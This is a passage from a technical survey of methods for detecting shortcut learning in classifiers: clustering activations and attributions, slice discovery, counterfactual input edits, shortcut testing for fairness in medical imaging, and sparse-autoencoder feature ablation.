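*Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (Adnan et al., 2022) instead tracks a classifier during training by estimating the mutual information between its inputs and its internal representation. G-AUDIT also uses mutual information to measure utility, but between a different pair of variables. A network that relies on one simple cue can discard most of the input, so the estimate can help show when in training the network starts relying on a shortcut. It does not identify the cue, and a low value may also mean that the intended task needs very little of the input.

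## Clustering activations, explanations and errors to find unnamed shortcuts

An investigator who has no particular shortcut in mind can group inputs that the trained model handles alike, look at a few members of each group, and try to name what they share. A common feature is much easier to name from twenty images in the same group, viewed side by side, than from thousands in random order. Researchers have grouped inputs by the model's activations, by the attributions that explain its predictions, and by its mistakes.

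### Why inputs that share a shortcut lie together

The last layer of a classifier can separate labels only by where the inputs' embeddings lie, so training moves the embeddings of inputs with the same label towards the same region. If the network relies on a marker, adding the marter to an image must shift its embedding towards the region for the label associated with the marker. Suppose this shift, $\mathbf{d}$, is about the same for every image. The diseased images then form two clouds, one around a point $\mathbf{a}$ for images without the marker and one around $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}$ for images with it. A clustering program can separate the clouds if $\mathbf{d}$ is long compared with the width of each cloud, which depends on everything else that varies between images, such as the pose, the exposure and the patient's build.

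A strong shortcut should be easier to find than a weak one. But a marker can shift an input's embedding even if the network's last layer ignores it, so a cluster of activations is evidence that the network encodes the marker, but not that it uses the marker to make predictions.

Some shortcuts hardly change the activations. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) added a small square to 25% of the airplane pictures in the CIFAR-10 image dataset, then tried to identify the marked airplanes as outliers along the direction in which the airplanes' activations varied most. The AUROC was barely above 0.5. The same test scored 1.0 when they instead put the square on 10% of all the pictures and relabelled those pictures "airplane", as an attacker might. A frog relabelled this way lies far from the real airplanes because only the square supports its label. The network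 may barely rely on the square when the picture shows a real airplane, since the wings and sky also support the label.

### Clustering explanations

In principle, an attribution map leaves out whatever the model encoded but did not use, so clustering the maps should bring an investigator closer to the features the model used. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach as spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy.

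SpRAy starts with a heatmap for every image of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. A neuron with a relevance of 6 that received contributions of 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the scores of the pixels add up to the output.

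The program then shrinks the heatmaps to a common small size and links each one to those most like it. Spectral clustering uses the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links to look for groups with many links inside them and few between them. If the heatmaps fell into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. With a few stray links between the groups, four are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. This jump, called the eigengap, suggests how many groups there are and how distinct they are.

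The best-known result comes from the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carry a photographer's tag near the bottom edge, which nobody had noticed. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model that is not a neural network, and used SpRAy to sort its horse heatmaps into four groups. In one group, the relevance lay on a horse and rider. In another, it lay on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of the sport. In the other two, it lay on the tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. The tag probably produced two clusters because a heatmap records position, and the tag sits in a different place in each format.

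To test whether the model used the tag, the researchers cut it out of horse pictures, which greatly lowered the "horse" score. They also pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network fine-tuned on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected its predictions.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had already spotted the tag by reading individual heatmaps, so the horse result shows that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. Their aeroplane result is better evidence that it can find a new one. The network's aeroplane heatmaps had large eigengaps, and in one cluster the relevance lay along the borders, where software had padded the pictures to make them square. Aeroplane photographs mostly have plain sky at the edges, so their padding was an even blue. The researchers had missed the relevance along the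 borders when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to compare the eigenvalues by hand. Anders and colleagues therefore gave each class a separability score, which is high when clusters lie far apart relative to their own spread. They checked the ranking by searching by hand for artefacts in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of an artefact. The ranking was close to random in the other two sets, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained artefacts. The artefacts they found included a watermark on images of garbage trucks, shop mannequins in the class "stole", and two different watermarks on images of cartons.

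A test with coloured digits gives a better idea of what SpRAy misses, because the researchers added the shortcut themselves. They made ten versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, colouring 20% of the images of one digit in each, and trained a network on each version. To measure reliance on colour, they coloured every validation digit and counted how often the network mistook it for the digit that had been coloured in training. The clusters separated clearly for six of the ten digits. The network trained on coloured 8s often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, but its separability score was close to zero, so the score alone would not have revealed the shortcut.

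### Clustering activations

Activations take less compute to collect than attributions and do not depend on the assumptions of an attribution method. In *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) cluster the activations of a vision transformer and then identify the image patches responsible. They tested the method on skin photographs with coloured bandages, knee X-rays with letter markers, and ImageNet pictures of cartons with Chinese watermarks.

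A vision transformer represents each patch of an image by a vector, called a token, and every layer updates all the tokens. Kuhn and colleagues take the tokens from the last layer $L$ and average them:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_L^t(x).$$

Here $h_L^t(x)$ is the token for patch $t$ of image $x$, and $T$ is the number of patches. The average leaves out the extra token that represents the whole image. Principal component analysis then reduces each average to 50 numbers by keeping the directions in which the images vary most. K-means then splits the images into two clusters. It assigns each image to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its images, and repeats until nothing changes. Every step uses validation images that the model did not see in training.

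The investigator keeps the 20 images nearest each centre and looks for the patches that make one cluster unlike the other. For this step Kuhn and colleagues use the "keys" from the last attention block, which are the vectors that tokens compare when the network decides how much information to pass between them. They average the keys of a patch $p$ over the 12 parallel attention heads to get $K(p)$, and compute the mean distance to every patch $q$ in the other cluster:

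$$P(p) = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{other}}|}\sum_{q \in C_{\text{other}}} \lVert K(p) - K(q) \rVert_2.$$

A patch of bare skin scores low because the other cluster has many similar patches, while a patch of yellow bandage scores high because it is far from nearly every patch there. The method keeps the 200 highest-scoring patches in each cluster. At the usual input size of 224 pixels, 20 images contain 3,920 patches, so this is about the top 5%.

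LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, writes a short description of each patch, and a text-only language model condenses the descriptions into a sentence. The sentences referred to letters and numbers such as "L", "R" and "14" for the knee X-rays, blue and yellow circles for the skin images, and Chinese writing for the cartons. In a user study, most participants could pick out the shortcut from such sentences.

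A person can decide at this point which cluster contains a shortcut. Kuhn and colleagues also give a formula that chooses automatically:

$$\arg\max_{c}\; \lambda_1 h_c + \lambda_2\, e^{-b_{dc}} + \lambda_3 \left(1 - e^{-b_{nc}}\right),$$

with equal weights $\lambda$ in their experiments.

The term $h_c$ is label homogeneity, $1 - H(C \mid K)/H(C)$, the share of the entropy of the labels $C$ removed by knowing the cluster $K$. A spurious feature occurs mostly with one label, so its cluster should contain mostly that label. In the skin data, 1,000 of the 2,000 benign training images show a bandage, compared with 10 of the 2,000 malignant ones. With those proportions, a cluster containing all the bandage images and no others would have a homogeneity of 0.92, and the cluster of all the remaining images would have a homogeneity of 0.08.

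The other two terms use the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A prediction of 95% scores 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong, so only confident mistakes bring the score near 1. Kuhn and colleagues compute it separately for the cluster's dominant label ($b_{dc}$) and for its other labels ($b_{nc}$). If the model relies on bandages, it should confidently classify lesions with a bandage as benign. This makes $b_{dc}$ small, because the prediction is right for the benign lesions, and $b_{nc}$ large, because it is wrong for the malignant ones. The exponentials bring the terms to a similar scale.

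*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) makes a similar assumption about confidence, and searches for shortcuts among the training images on which the model's output has the lowest entropy. This is reasonable, but models are also confident about images that are easy to classify without a shortcut. The estimate of $b_{nc}$ can be fragile too. The skin validation set is a tenth the size of the training set and has similar proportions, so it contains about one malignant lesion with a bandage. Apart from that image, $b_{nc}$ depends on images that k-means put in the wrong cluster.

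The supplement to *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* reports clustering accuracies of 76.0% on the skin images, 100% on the knee X-rays and 91.6% on the cartons. If accuracy here means agreement with the presence of the shortcut, the skin result is weak. The last layer of a classifier is organised around the label, so k-means may be separating benign from malignant images, which alone would score about 75% with these proportions. The carton result has a similar problem if nearly all the carton pictures are watermarked, because separating cartons from the other class would then look like finding the watermark. Only the knee result clearly shows the activations dividing by marker.

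The later steps can make up for poor clusters. Even if one cluster simply groups benign images, its most distinctive patches may well be bandages, since the other cluster has almost no bandages. The researchers inspected 200 high-scoring skin patches by hand, and every patch from the shortcut cluster contained a bandage.

### Removing the flagged patches

To test whether the model uses these patches, Kuhn and colleagues delete similar ones from test images. A transformer accepts any number of tokens, so they can drop a patch instead of painting over it. They drop it after the network has encoded each patch's position, so the remaining patches keep their places. The table shows accuracy on a conflicting group from each dataset, averaged over three training runs.

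| Group | Original model | Patches removed | Patches removed, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritic knees with a marker | 37.3% | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Malignant lesions with a bandage | 51.7% | 61.0% | 74.7% |
| Storage boxes with a watermark | 69.0% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The middle column is the best evidence that the model uses the feature. The weights are the same as in the original model and only the input has changed, yet many wrong answers have become right, which is evidence that the feature causes errors. The retrained models are weaker evidence because retraining can improve a model for other reasons.

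The knee test set has four groups of equal size. Accuracy on arthritic knees with a marker rose by 42.7 points, but average accuracy rose by only 4.2, from 76.5% to 80.7%, so the other three groups must have lost about 26 points between them. The program removed nothing from knees without a marker, so the loss must be on healthy knees with one, where the marker had indicated the correct answer. This is what one would expect if the model used the marker as evidence of a healthy knee. It could also happen if deleting any patches made the model more likely to predict arthritis, so deleting the same number of random patches would be a useful control.

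After the program removed bandage patches from the skin images, the model still misclassified 39% of the malignant lesions with a bandage. The program may have missed some patches. But retraining only the last layer on the cleaned images gained another 13.7 points, so part of the problem seems to be the weight this layer gives to what remains.

The place where the patches are removed also matters. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) ran classifiers on pairs of images with and without a cue. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the image without it. This cancelled most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but not in later ones, because by then the cue's influence had spread to other locations. Kuhn and colleagues delete patches at the input, before any spreading, which makes theirs a stronger test. However, they choose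 the patches from last-layer keys, and by that layer a patch's key may partly reflect neighboring patches.

Kuhn and colleagues also report that they had difficulty applying their method to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They expected the distinctive patches to show gender, but they showed clothing colour, jewellery and neckties. The supplement also lists shirt collars, and reports that when the researchers removed one shortcut, the model used another. Their transformer already scored above 90% on its worst group, so there may have been no single large shortcut to find.

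### Grouping the mistakes

The model classified most of the images in a cluster of activations or explanations correctly. Researchers can instead start from the errors and look for what they have in common. They call a set of similar inputs with an unusually high error rate a slice, and the search for such sets slice discovery.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) introduces GEORGE, which clusters an ordinary model's features within each class. GEORGE uses these clusters as proxies for unlabelled subclasses, and the lowest accuracy among them estimates the model's worst-group accuracy. It then trains a new model with group DRO, treating the clusters as groups. The paper does not establish when an ordinary model's features separate the subclasses well enough for the method to work.

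*Domino* (2022) groups inputs in the embedding space of a separate model trained on both images and text. Its mixture model also uses the classifier's errors, so each group, or slice, tends to contain images that look alike and that the classifier gets wrong in the same way. Text lies in the same space, so Domino can describe each slice by retrieving a nearby phrase. It needs only the classifier's predictions, not its activations. However, the phrase comes from the separate model, so it describes the images and may not give the reason for the errors. Domino also finds slices less reliably when their error rate is only slightly raised.

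*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, ICML 2026) tries to take its descriptions from the classifier itself. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first estimate the probability of each concept in a list, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the label from those probabilities alone. A wrong label must therefore come from a wrong concept estimate or from the way the model combined correct ones.

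The method uses only the validation images that the model misclassified. It begins by measuring how much each concept matters to the prediction:

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\hat y_{\hat c_i = 0} \,\Vert\, \hat y\right) + \hat c_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\hat y_{\hat c_i = 1} \,\Vert\, \hat y\right).$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability of concept $i$, $\hat y$ is the model's prediction, and $\hat y_{\hat c_i = 1}$ is the prediction after someone sets the concept to "present". $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two probability distributions are. The score is the expected change in the prediction if someone replaced the model's estimate with a definite yes or no. One weakness is that the score is zero when the model is completely certain of a concept, even if the model is wrong, because setting the concept to the value it already has changes nothing.

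CB-SLICE keeps the highest-scoring concepts for each class and clusters the errors by the values of those concepts. It uses a Gaussian mixture model, which assumes that each slice follows a Gaussian distribution. Extra terms in the training objective favour slices whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. CB-SLICE describes each slice by the concepts that, if changed, would do most to move its members into a different slice.

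Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known slices, such as landbirds in front of water or cats outdoors. The table gives two scores, separated by a slash, for models whose concept stage was trained before the label stage. The first is the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members that belong to the matching true slice, and the second is the same share for the whole discovered slice.

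| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.03 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.13 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.05 / 0.08 |

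CB-SLICE did best in almost every comparison, though GEORGE matched it on the ten most typical members in MetaShift. Part of the advantage probably comes from discarding the correct predictions at the start, as Konforti and colleagues suggest. Conflicting groups are rare among all images but common among errors, so even a crude grouping of the errors would look fairly pure. Running k-means on the errors alone would show how much the rest of the method adds.

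The concept lists also included the shortcuts themselves, with the background listed for the Waterbirds model and "red", the planted cue, for the digit model. CB-SLICE can therefore show which named concepts combine to produce errors, but it cannot find a cue that is missing from the list. It can still be informative about the listed concepts. In one slice of landbirds that the model took for waterbirds, the main concept was "medium size", which belongs to waterbirds about 94% of the time in this dataset. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its mistakes.

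Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for the shortcut without naming it at all. If a model labels some landbirds "waterbird", then whatever they share with the real waterbirds is a candidate shortcut, since it cannot be what defines the class. The program collects the images that the model labels "waterbird", rightly or wrongly, and takes their embeddings $\mathbf{v}$. It then learns a small set of $K$ directions, the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{A}$, and projects each embedding onto them:

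$$\mathbf{s} = \mathbf{A}(\mathbf{A}^{\top}\mathbf{A})^{-1}\mathbf{A}^{\top}\,\mathbf{v}.$$

Training adjusts $\mathbf{A}$ so that the model still answers "waterbird" from $\mathbf{s}$ alone and $\mathbf{s}$ stays close to the original embedding. This produces a set of directions without descriptions, so a person would still have to work out what they represent.

To show that the directions matter, Zheng and colleagues retrained the last layer so that it could no longer predict the label from them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds, from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA, and from 22.0% to 75.0% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. It also rose on two text datasets. But retraining against random directions also helped, so the gains are weak evidence that the program found the actual shortcut.

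The researchers also point out that six directions worked best on CheXpert, which has six combinations of race and gender. This may be a coincidence, because a model could represent three racial categories and two genders with only three directions.

### Searching with only the output probabilities

Many commercial models return only probabilities, and an outside auditor may not have the training data. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) replaces clustering with a search over descriptions. A text-to-image model draws a picture from a short prompt, and the classifier returns its probability for the class of interest. The program uses that probability to write an instruction, based on whether it is rising and how far it still has to rise. One language model then criticises the prompt and another rewrites it. The program keeps the most successful prompts and tests their words one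 at a time, generating a separate picture for each word. A step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so the maximum of 1,000 steps would take a little over four hours per class.

The auditor starts from a prompt such as "a picture of a bird". Whenever the classifier is confident about a picture, LLaVA lists five things in it, and the program finds the most common descriptions. On Waterbirds, this gave "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds, which matches the known shortcut.

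Carnemolla and colleagues tested the descriptions by using them to sort the training images into groups, then training a new classifier with group DRO. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.6% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for ordinary training. Group DRO with the true group labels reached 89.9% and 90.0%. The descriptions were evidently good enough to recover the groups, although this check needs the training data, which the search does not.

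The counts may also reflect what the image generator tends to produce. If it usually draws a perching bird when prompted for a bird, "branch" will be common whether or not the classifier responds to branches. Comparing the counts with those for images the classifier rejects would help distinguish the two explanations. UNBOX also failed on cues that are hard to put into words. For "howler monkey", where the classifier seems to respond to fine textures in dense foliage, the search alternated between descriptions without settling on one.

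### What the methods assume

Clustering methods need a number of clusters, which the data rarely determine. Kuhn and colleagues always use two. With three, worst-group accuracy on the skin images after patch removal was 56.7% instead of 61.0%, a small difference given the variation between runs. But two clusters can capture only one division, the one that changes the activations most. Konforti and colleagues suggest adding slices until their training objective stops improving. On the digit sums, this happened between 5 and 10 slices, where recovery of the known slices also levelled off.

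The best layer for clustering can depend on the class. When Anders and colleagues clustered attributions at different depths of a network, the "laptop" images separated best at the input, where one cluster contained almost identical pictures of laptop lids. The "swimming trunks" images separated best at an intermediate layer.

The methods also need different kinds of variation in the data. SpRAy needs a class in which only some images contain the cue. It could separate tagged from untagged horses even if no other animal in the dataset had a tag. Slice discovery needs images on which the cue leads to a mistake. If the earlier hospital archive lacked its 100 conflicting images, the marker reader would make no errors, so GEORGE would find no weak cluster and CB-SLICE would have nothing to cluster. SpRAy would also fail, because every diseased image would have the marker and there would be no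 second strategy to contrast with it. Zheng and colleagues met a mild form of this problem on Waterbirds. The model classified most of the training images correctly, so their method hardly improved on ordinary training when they searched those images, and they had to use held-out images instead. UNBOX can avoid the problem because it generates its own images, including combinations that never occur in the archive.

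Many of the methods work best when one shortcut dominates. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) examines that assumption by extending OSCAR, which produces one map of suspicious regions for a whole dataset. The extension computes a map for each image and clusters the maps. Across five datasets, including faces, chest X-rays and skin images, it found several distinct patterns in the same dataset, with different error rates. A single average map would have merged these patterns. The method still requires a known sensitive attribute, such as the patient's sex, so it can reveal unexpected regions where a model picks up that attribute, but it can't discover attributes that nobody thought to specify.

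### When a cluster is a legitimate subtype

The most distinct cluster is not necessarily a shortcut, because a class can contain several kinds of thing and a good model may well recognise each in its own way. In the "swimming trunks" class, the two clusters that contributed most to separability contained good pictures of swimming trunks. Only the third, out of 32, looked like a shortcut, with bare male torsos in every picture.

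Kuhn and colleagues' formula does not protect against this. Suppose that one kind of harmless mole has a distinctive look, and that a few cancers look like it. They will form a cluster with mostly benign labels, and the model will confidently classify all of them as benign, including the cancers. All three terms in the formula will be high even though the model is relying on the lesion, as it should. The errors are dangerous, but removing the patches that contain the mole would make the model worse.

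The same is true of slices. In the digit sums, CB-SLICE found a group of errors in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2. These errors come from misreading a shape, not from a spurious feature. Other slices contain combinations that were merely rare in training. Zheng and colleagues' reasoning has a similar gap, because two classes can share features that are relevant to both. A cancer and a harmless mole may both be dark and round, so a model could confuse them without relying on anything outside the lesion.

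*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to make the distinction automatically. It maps how the internal features of a vision transformer feed into one another, and calls a feature spurious if the model relies on it to predict a class but the feature rarely appears with that class in unbiased data. In an ImageNet model, it identified "graffiti" as a spurious feature for freight cars and "bird feeder" as one for hummingbirds. The rule requires data without the accidental correlation, and it would also flag features of a rare but genuine subtype.

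When the images in a cluster share a tag or a bandage, a person can usually tell by looking whether the cluster reflects a shortcut. Medical clusters can be harder to judge. Chest X-rays that show drains may also show large lung collapses, and looking at the images cannot reveal which of the two the model responds to. An investigator has to change one while keeping the other fixed to find out.

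## Changing the suspected feature and watching the prediction

Watching a model's predictions without changing its inputs can mislead an investigator about which features it uses. In the hospital archive from the first section, the lesion reader ignores the marker, but it still returns "diseased" for 860 of the 1,000 marked images and only 140 of the 1,000 unmarked ones, because the marker and the lesion usually occur together. An investigator who saw that gap of 72 percentage points could wrongly conclude that the model uses the marker. Painting out the marker shows which model depends on it. The lesion reader's predictions do not change, while the marker reader's change from "diseased" to "healthy" on all 1,000 marked images.

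An investigator can change the suspected feature in the input, in the network's internal representation or during training. Editing the input tests a trained model one case at a time. The other two methods are useful for attributes that nobody can edit in the input, such as a patient's age, and for finding out what led a model to rely on a cue.

### Rewriting the input

Text is convenient for this because a program can check whether a cue is gone. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the whole process for text classifiers, for about $10 in language-model fees per run. Their main task is natural language inference, in which the classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models whose shortcuts on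 this task were already known, so they could compare their results with earlier findings.

To start the search, GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a one-line program that returns true or false, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains "never", "no" or "not". This produced 625 candidates, and removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava then kept patterns associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part, and took the ten with the highest scores.

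A screening test then looks for signs that the classifier relies on a cue. It uses examples where the cue suggests one label but the correct label is another, and asks whether the classifier gives the suggested label more often than it does when the cue is absent. Suppose the cue is a negation word, which suggests contradiction. Among 400 examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, the classifier answers "contradiction" on 60, or 15%. Among 1,600 examples that have no negation word and are not contradictions either, it does so on 128, or 8%. The overall rate is 188 out of 2,000, or 9.4%, and the test statistic is

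$$z = \frac{0.15-0.08}{\sqrt{0.094 \times 0.906 \times \left(\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{1600}\right)}} \approx 4.3.$$

The test is one-sided because only an excess of errors towards the suggested label indicates reliance. Ravuru and Srivastava use a p-value threshold of 0.01, which requires $z$ to exceed 2.33, so this cue passes. With the same two rates but a quarter as many examples, $z$ would be 2.1 and the cue would fail.

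The screen still shows only an association. Sentences with negation may be harder to tell from contradictions for reasons unrelated to the negation word itself. All ten cues passed the screen for both classifiers, including several that the next stage rejected.

In that next stage, GPT-4o rewrites examples that contain the cue, changing as little as possible. The one-line program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the correct label still holds. If a rewrite fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. For each accepted pair, the program computes

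$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x^{\text{cf}}) - p(y_k \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the original text, $x^{\text{cf}}$ is the rewritten one and $y_k$ is the label that the cue suggests. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. They measure probabilities, not changed answers. A fall of 15 points from 0.95 leaves the answer as it was, while the same fall from 0.55 could change it.

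By this test, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, and each model used the same cues in all three training runs. The table shows five of the cues. The odds ratio measures how strongly a cue is associated with the label in the data, and 1 means no association.

| Cue | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Mean shift, BERT (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
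| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always" or similar in premise, "never" or similar in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row to show that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The general point is right, but this row is weak evidence for it. BERT's average fall was almost as large as for the negation cue, and the result was not significant because there were only 27 pairs. They calculate that a test of that size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting such an effect, so "not confirmed" would be a fairer description than "not used".

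The difference between the two classifiers is more convincing, and it also helps to test whether predictions shifted because the rewrites changed the correct labels. A human reviewer checked 50 of the rewrites for this task and judged that five no longer clearly had their original label. If a rewrite turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, a good classifier should lower its probability of contradiction, so label changes in a tenth of the pairs could lower the average by up to 10 points without any shortcut. But on the cue in the fourth row, RoBERTa, the more accurate model, showed practically no shift on the same 78 rewrites. Label changes are therefore unlikely to explain BERT's shift on that cue, though they could still account for part of the effect on cues that moved both classifiers.

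Retraining gives some further support. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT to rely less on the confirmed cues, its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on word overlap.

They also applied the method to CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. All ten cues passed, and the edits lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by between 24 and 67 points. Most of the cues were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which a toxicity classifier should not penalise. But the largest effect came from words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. The edits can show that a classifier depends on a word, but a person still has to judge whether that dependence is appropriate.

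In film reviews, the method found no shortcuts. Removing words like "excellent" shifted the average prediction by less than one point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. The rule that rewrites must keep the label probably also helps explain the small shift. A favourable review that loses "excellent" has to remain favourable, so other praise stays in or replaces it. A classifier could therefore depend heavily on words of praise as a group and still show no effect when one is removed.

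### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Deleting a word from a text is easy, but nobody can change a patient's apparent age in a chest X-ray without changing other features too. Age also raises the risk of many diseases, so it may be reasonable for a model to use it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, addressed both problems by varying how much a model encodes age and measuring whether its fairness changed. They counted the use of age as a shortcut only if it affected fairness without considerably improving performance.

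Brown and colleagues trained networks with shared layers and two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age. During training, the errors in each output are used to correct the shared layers. They multiplied the corrections from the age output by a scaling factor. A large positive factor makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one reverses the corrections, so the layers lose information about age. The team trained five models with each of 25 factors, for a total of 125 models per dataset.

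To measure how strongly each model encoded age, they trained a probe to predict age from the model's shared layers. The probe's average error was 11.9 years for ordinary models trained to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 6.4 years for a network built only to predict age and 13.6 years for guessing the mean age every time.

They then plotted each model's age error against its unfairness, measured as how much its true and false positive rates vary with age. If encoding age causes the unfairness, models with a larger age error should be fairer, and the rank correlation $\rho$ should be negative. Brown and colleagues also made biased and balanced versions of the X-ray data by dropping selected images. The acne results come from a separate model for skin conditions.

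| Task and training data | Difference in mean age between patients with and without the condition | $\rho$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | removed | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

In the first three rows, the test behaves as hoped, giving a strong signal in the biased data and none in the balanced data. The experiment also shows that a probe can establish little by itself. Among models from which the probe could read age about equally well, with an error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data.

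Brown and colleagues used the acne result to argue that unfairness can have causes other than shortcut learning. The skin model encoded age strongly, and its performance on acne varied by up to 53% per decade, but the correlation between the two was not significant. They concluded that a shortcut does not appear to be the cause, which seems too firm. The correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they accepted as a sign of shortcut learning in the original X-ray data. Only the X-ray correlation passed the usual significance threshold, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

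They also tested whether models that detect an enlarged heart use race as a shortcut. This time they measured encoding by how accurately a probe could predict race, so a positive correlation indicates a shortcut. The correlation was 0.469. Some of the models were fairer than the ordinary model and performed just as well. For effusion, reducing the encoding of age slightly reduced performance.

Shortcut testing requires training many new models, so its results describe a dataset and a type of network more than the particular model a hospital has bought. Training a network to discard information about age may also remove signs of disease that are more common in older people. Fairness could then change for reasons other than the loss of age information.

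### Switching off features inside a finished model

An investigator can test a model by suppressing part of its internal representation without changing its weights. Single neurons are poor targets because many respond to both the shortcut and the intended feature. Researchers have therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's activations using a larger set of features. Training penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active for any one input, and each is more likely to represent one recognisable thing.

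In 2024, Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find a shortcut in a classifier built from Pythia-70M, a small language model. The classifier identifies a person's profession from a biography. In the available training data, all the nurses were women and all the professors were men, so the classifier could use either gender or profession, and no test on that data could have shown which it used. On balanced data, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession 62% of the time.

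Marks and colleagues' method did not need the balanced data. They identified the 67 sparse features that contributed most to the classifier's answers on the original biographies. A person then read examples of text that activated each feature and judged that 55 of the features concerned gender. Setting those 55 to zero raised accuracy on profession from 62% to 89%. Accuracy reached 93% after they also retrained the last layer on the original biographies, which made the classifier as accurate as one trained on balanced data.

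The rise from 62% to 89% is strong evidence that the classifier used gender, since removing features it had ignored would have made little difference. Slice discovery would have found nothing here, because the classifier could use gender without making mistakes on the original biographies. But removing features requires a person to recognise what each one represents. This is easy for a feature that responds to the word "she", but it would be much harder to tell a feature for "true" from one for "what well-informed people believe", and confusing the two would leave the shortcut in place.

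Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, choose which features to remove by calculation instead of a person's judgment. They correlate the presence of the shortcut in a small set of labelled images with the activity of each sparse feature, then set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero. The classifier's weights do not change. The version that needed the fewest labels used 50 images from a single class. For the skin photographs, these were 25 benign lesions with a coloured bandage and 25 without. Since all 50 have the same diagnosis, a feature cannot correlate with the bandage merely because it responds to benign lesions.

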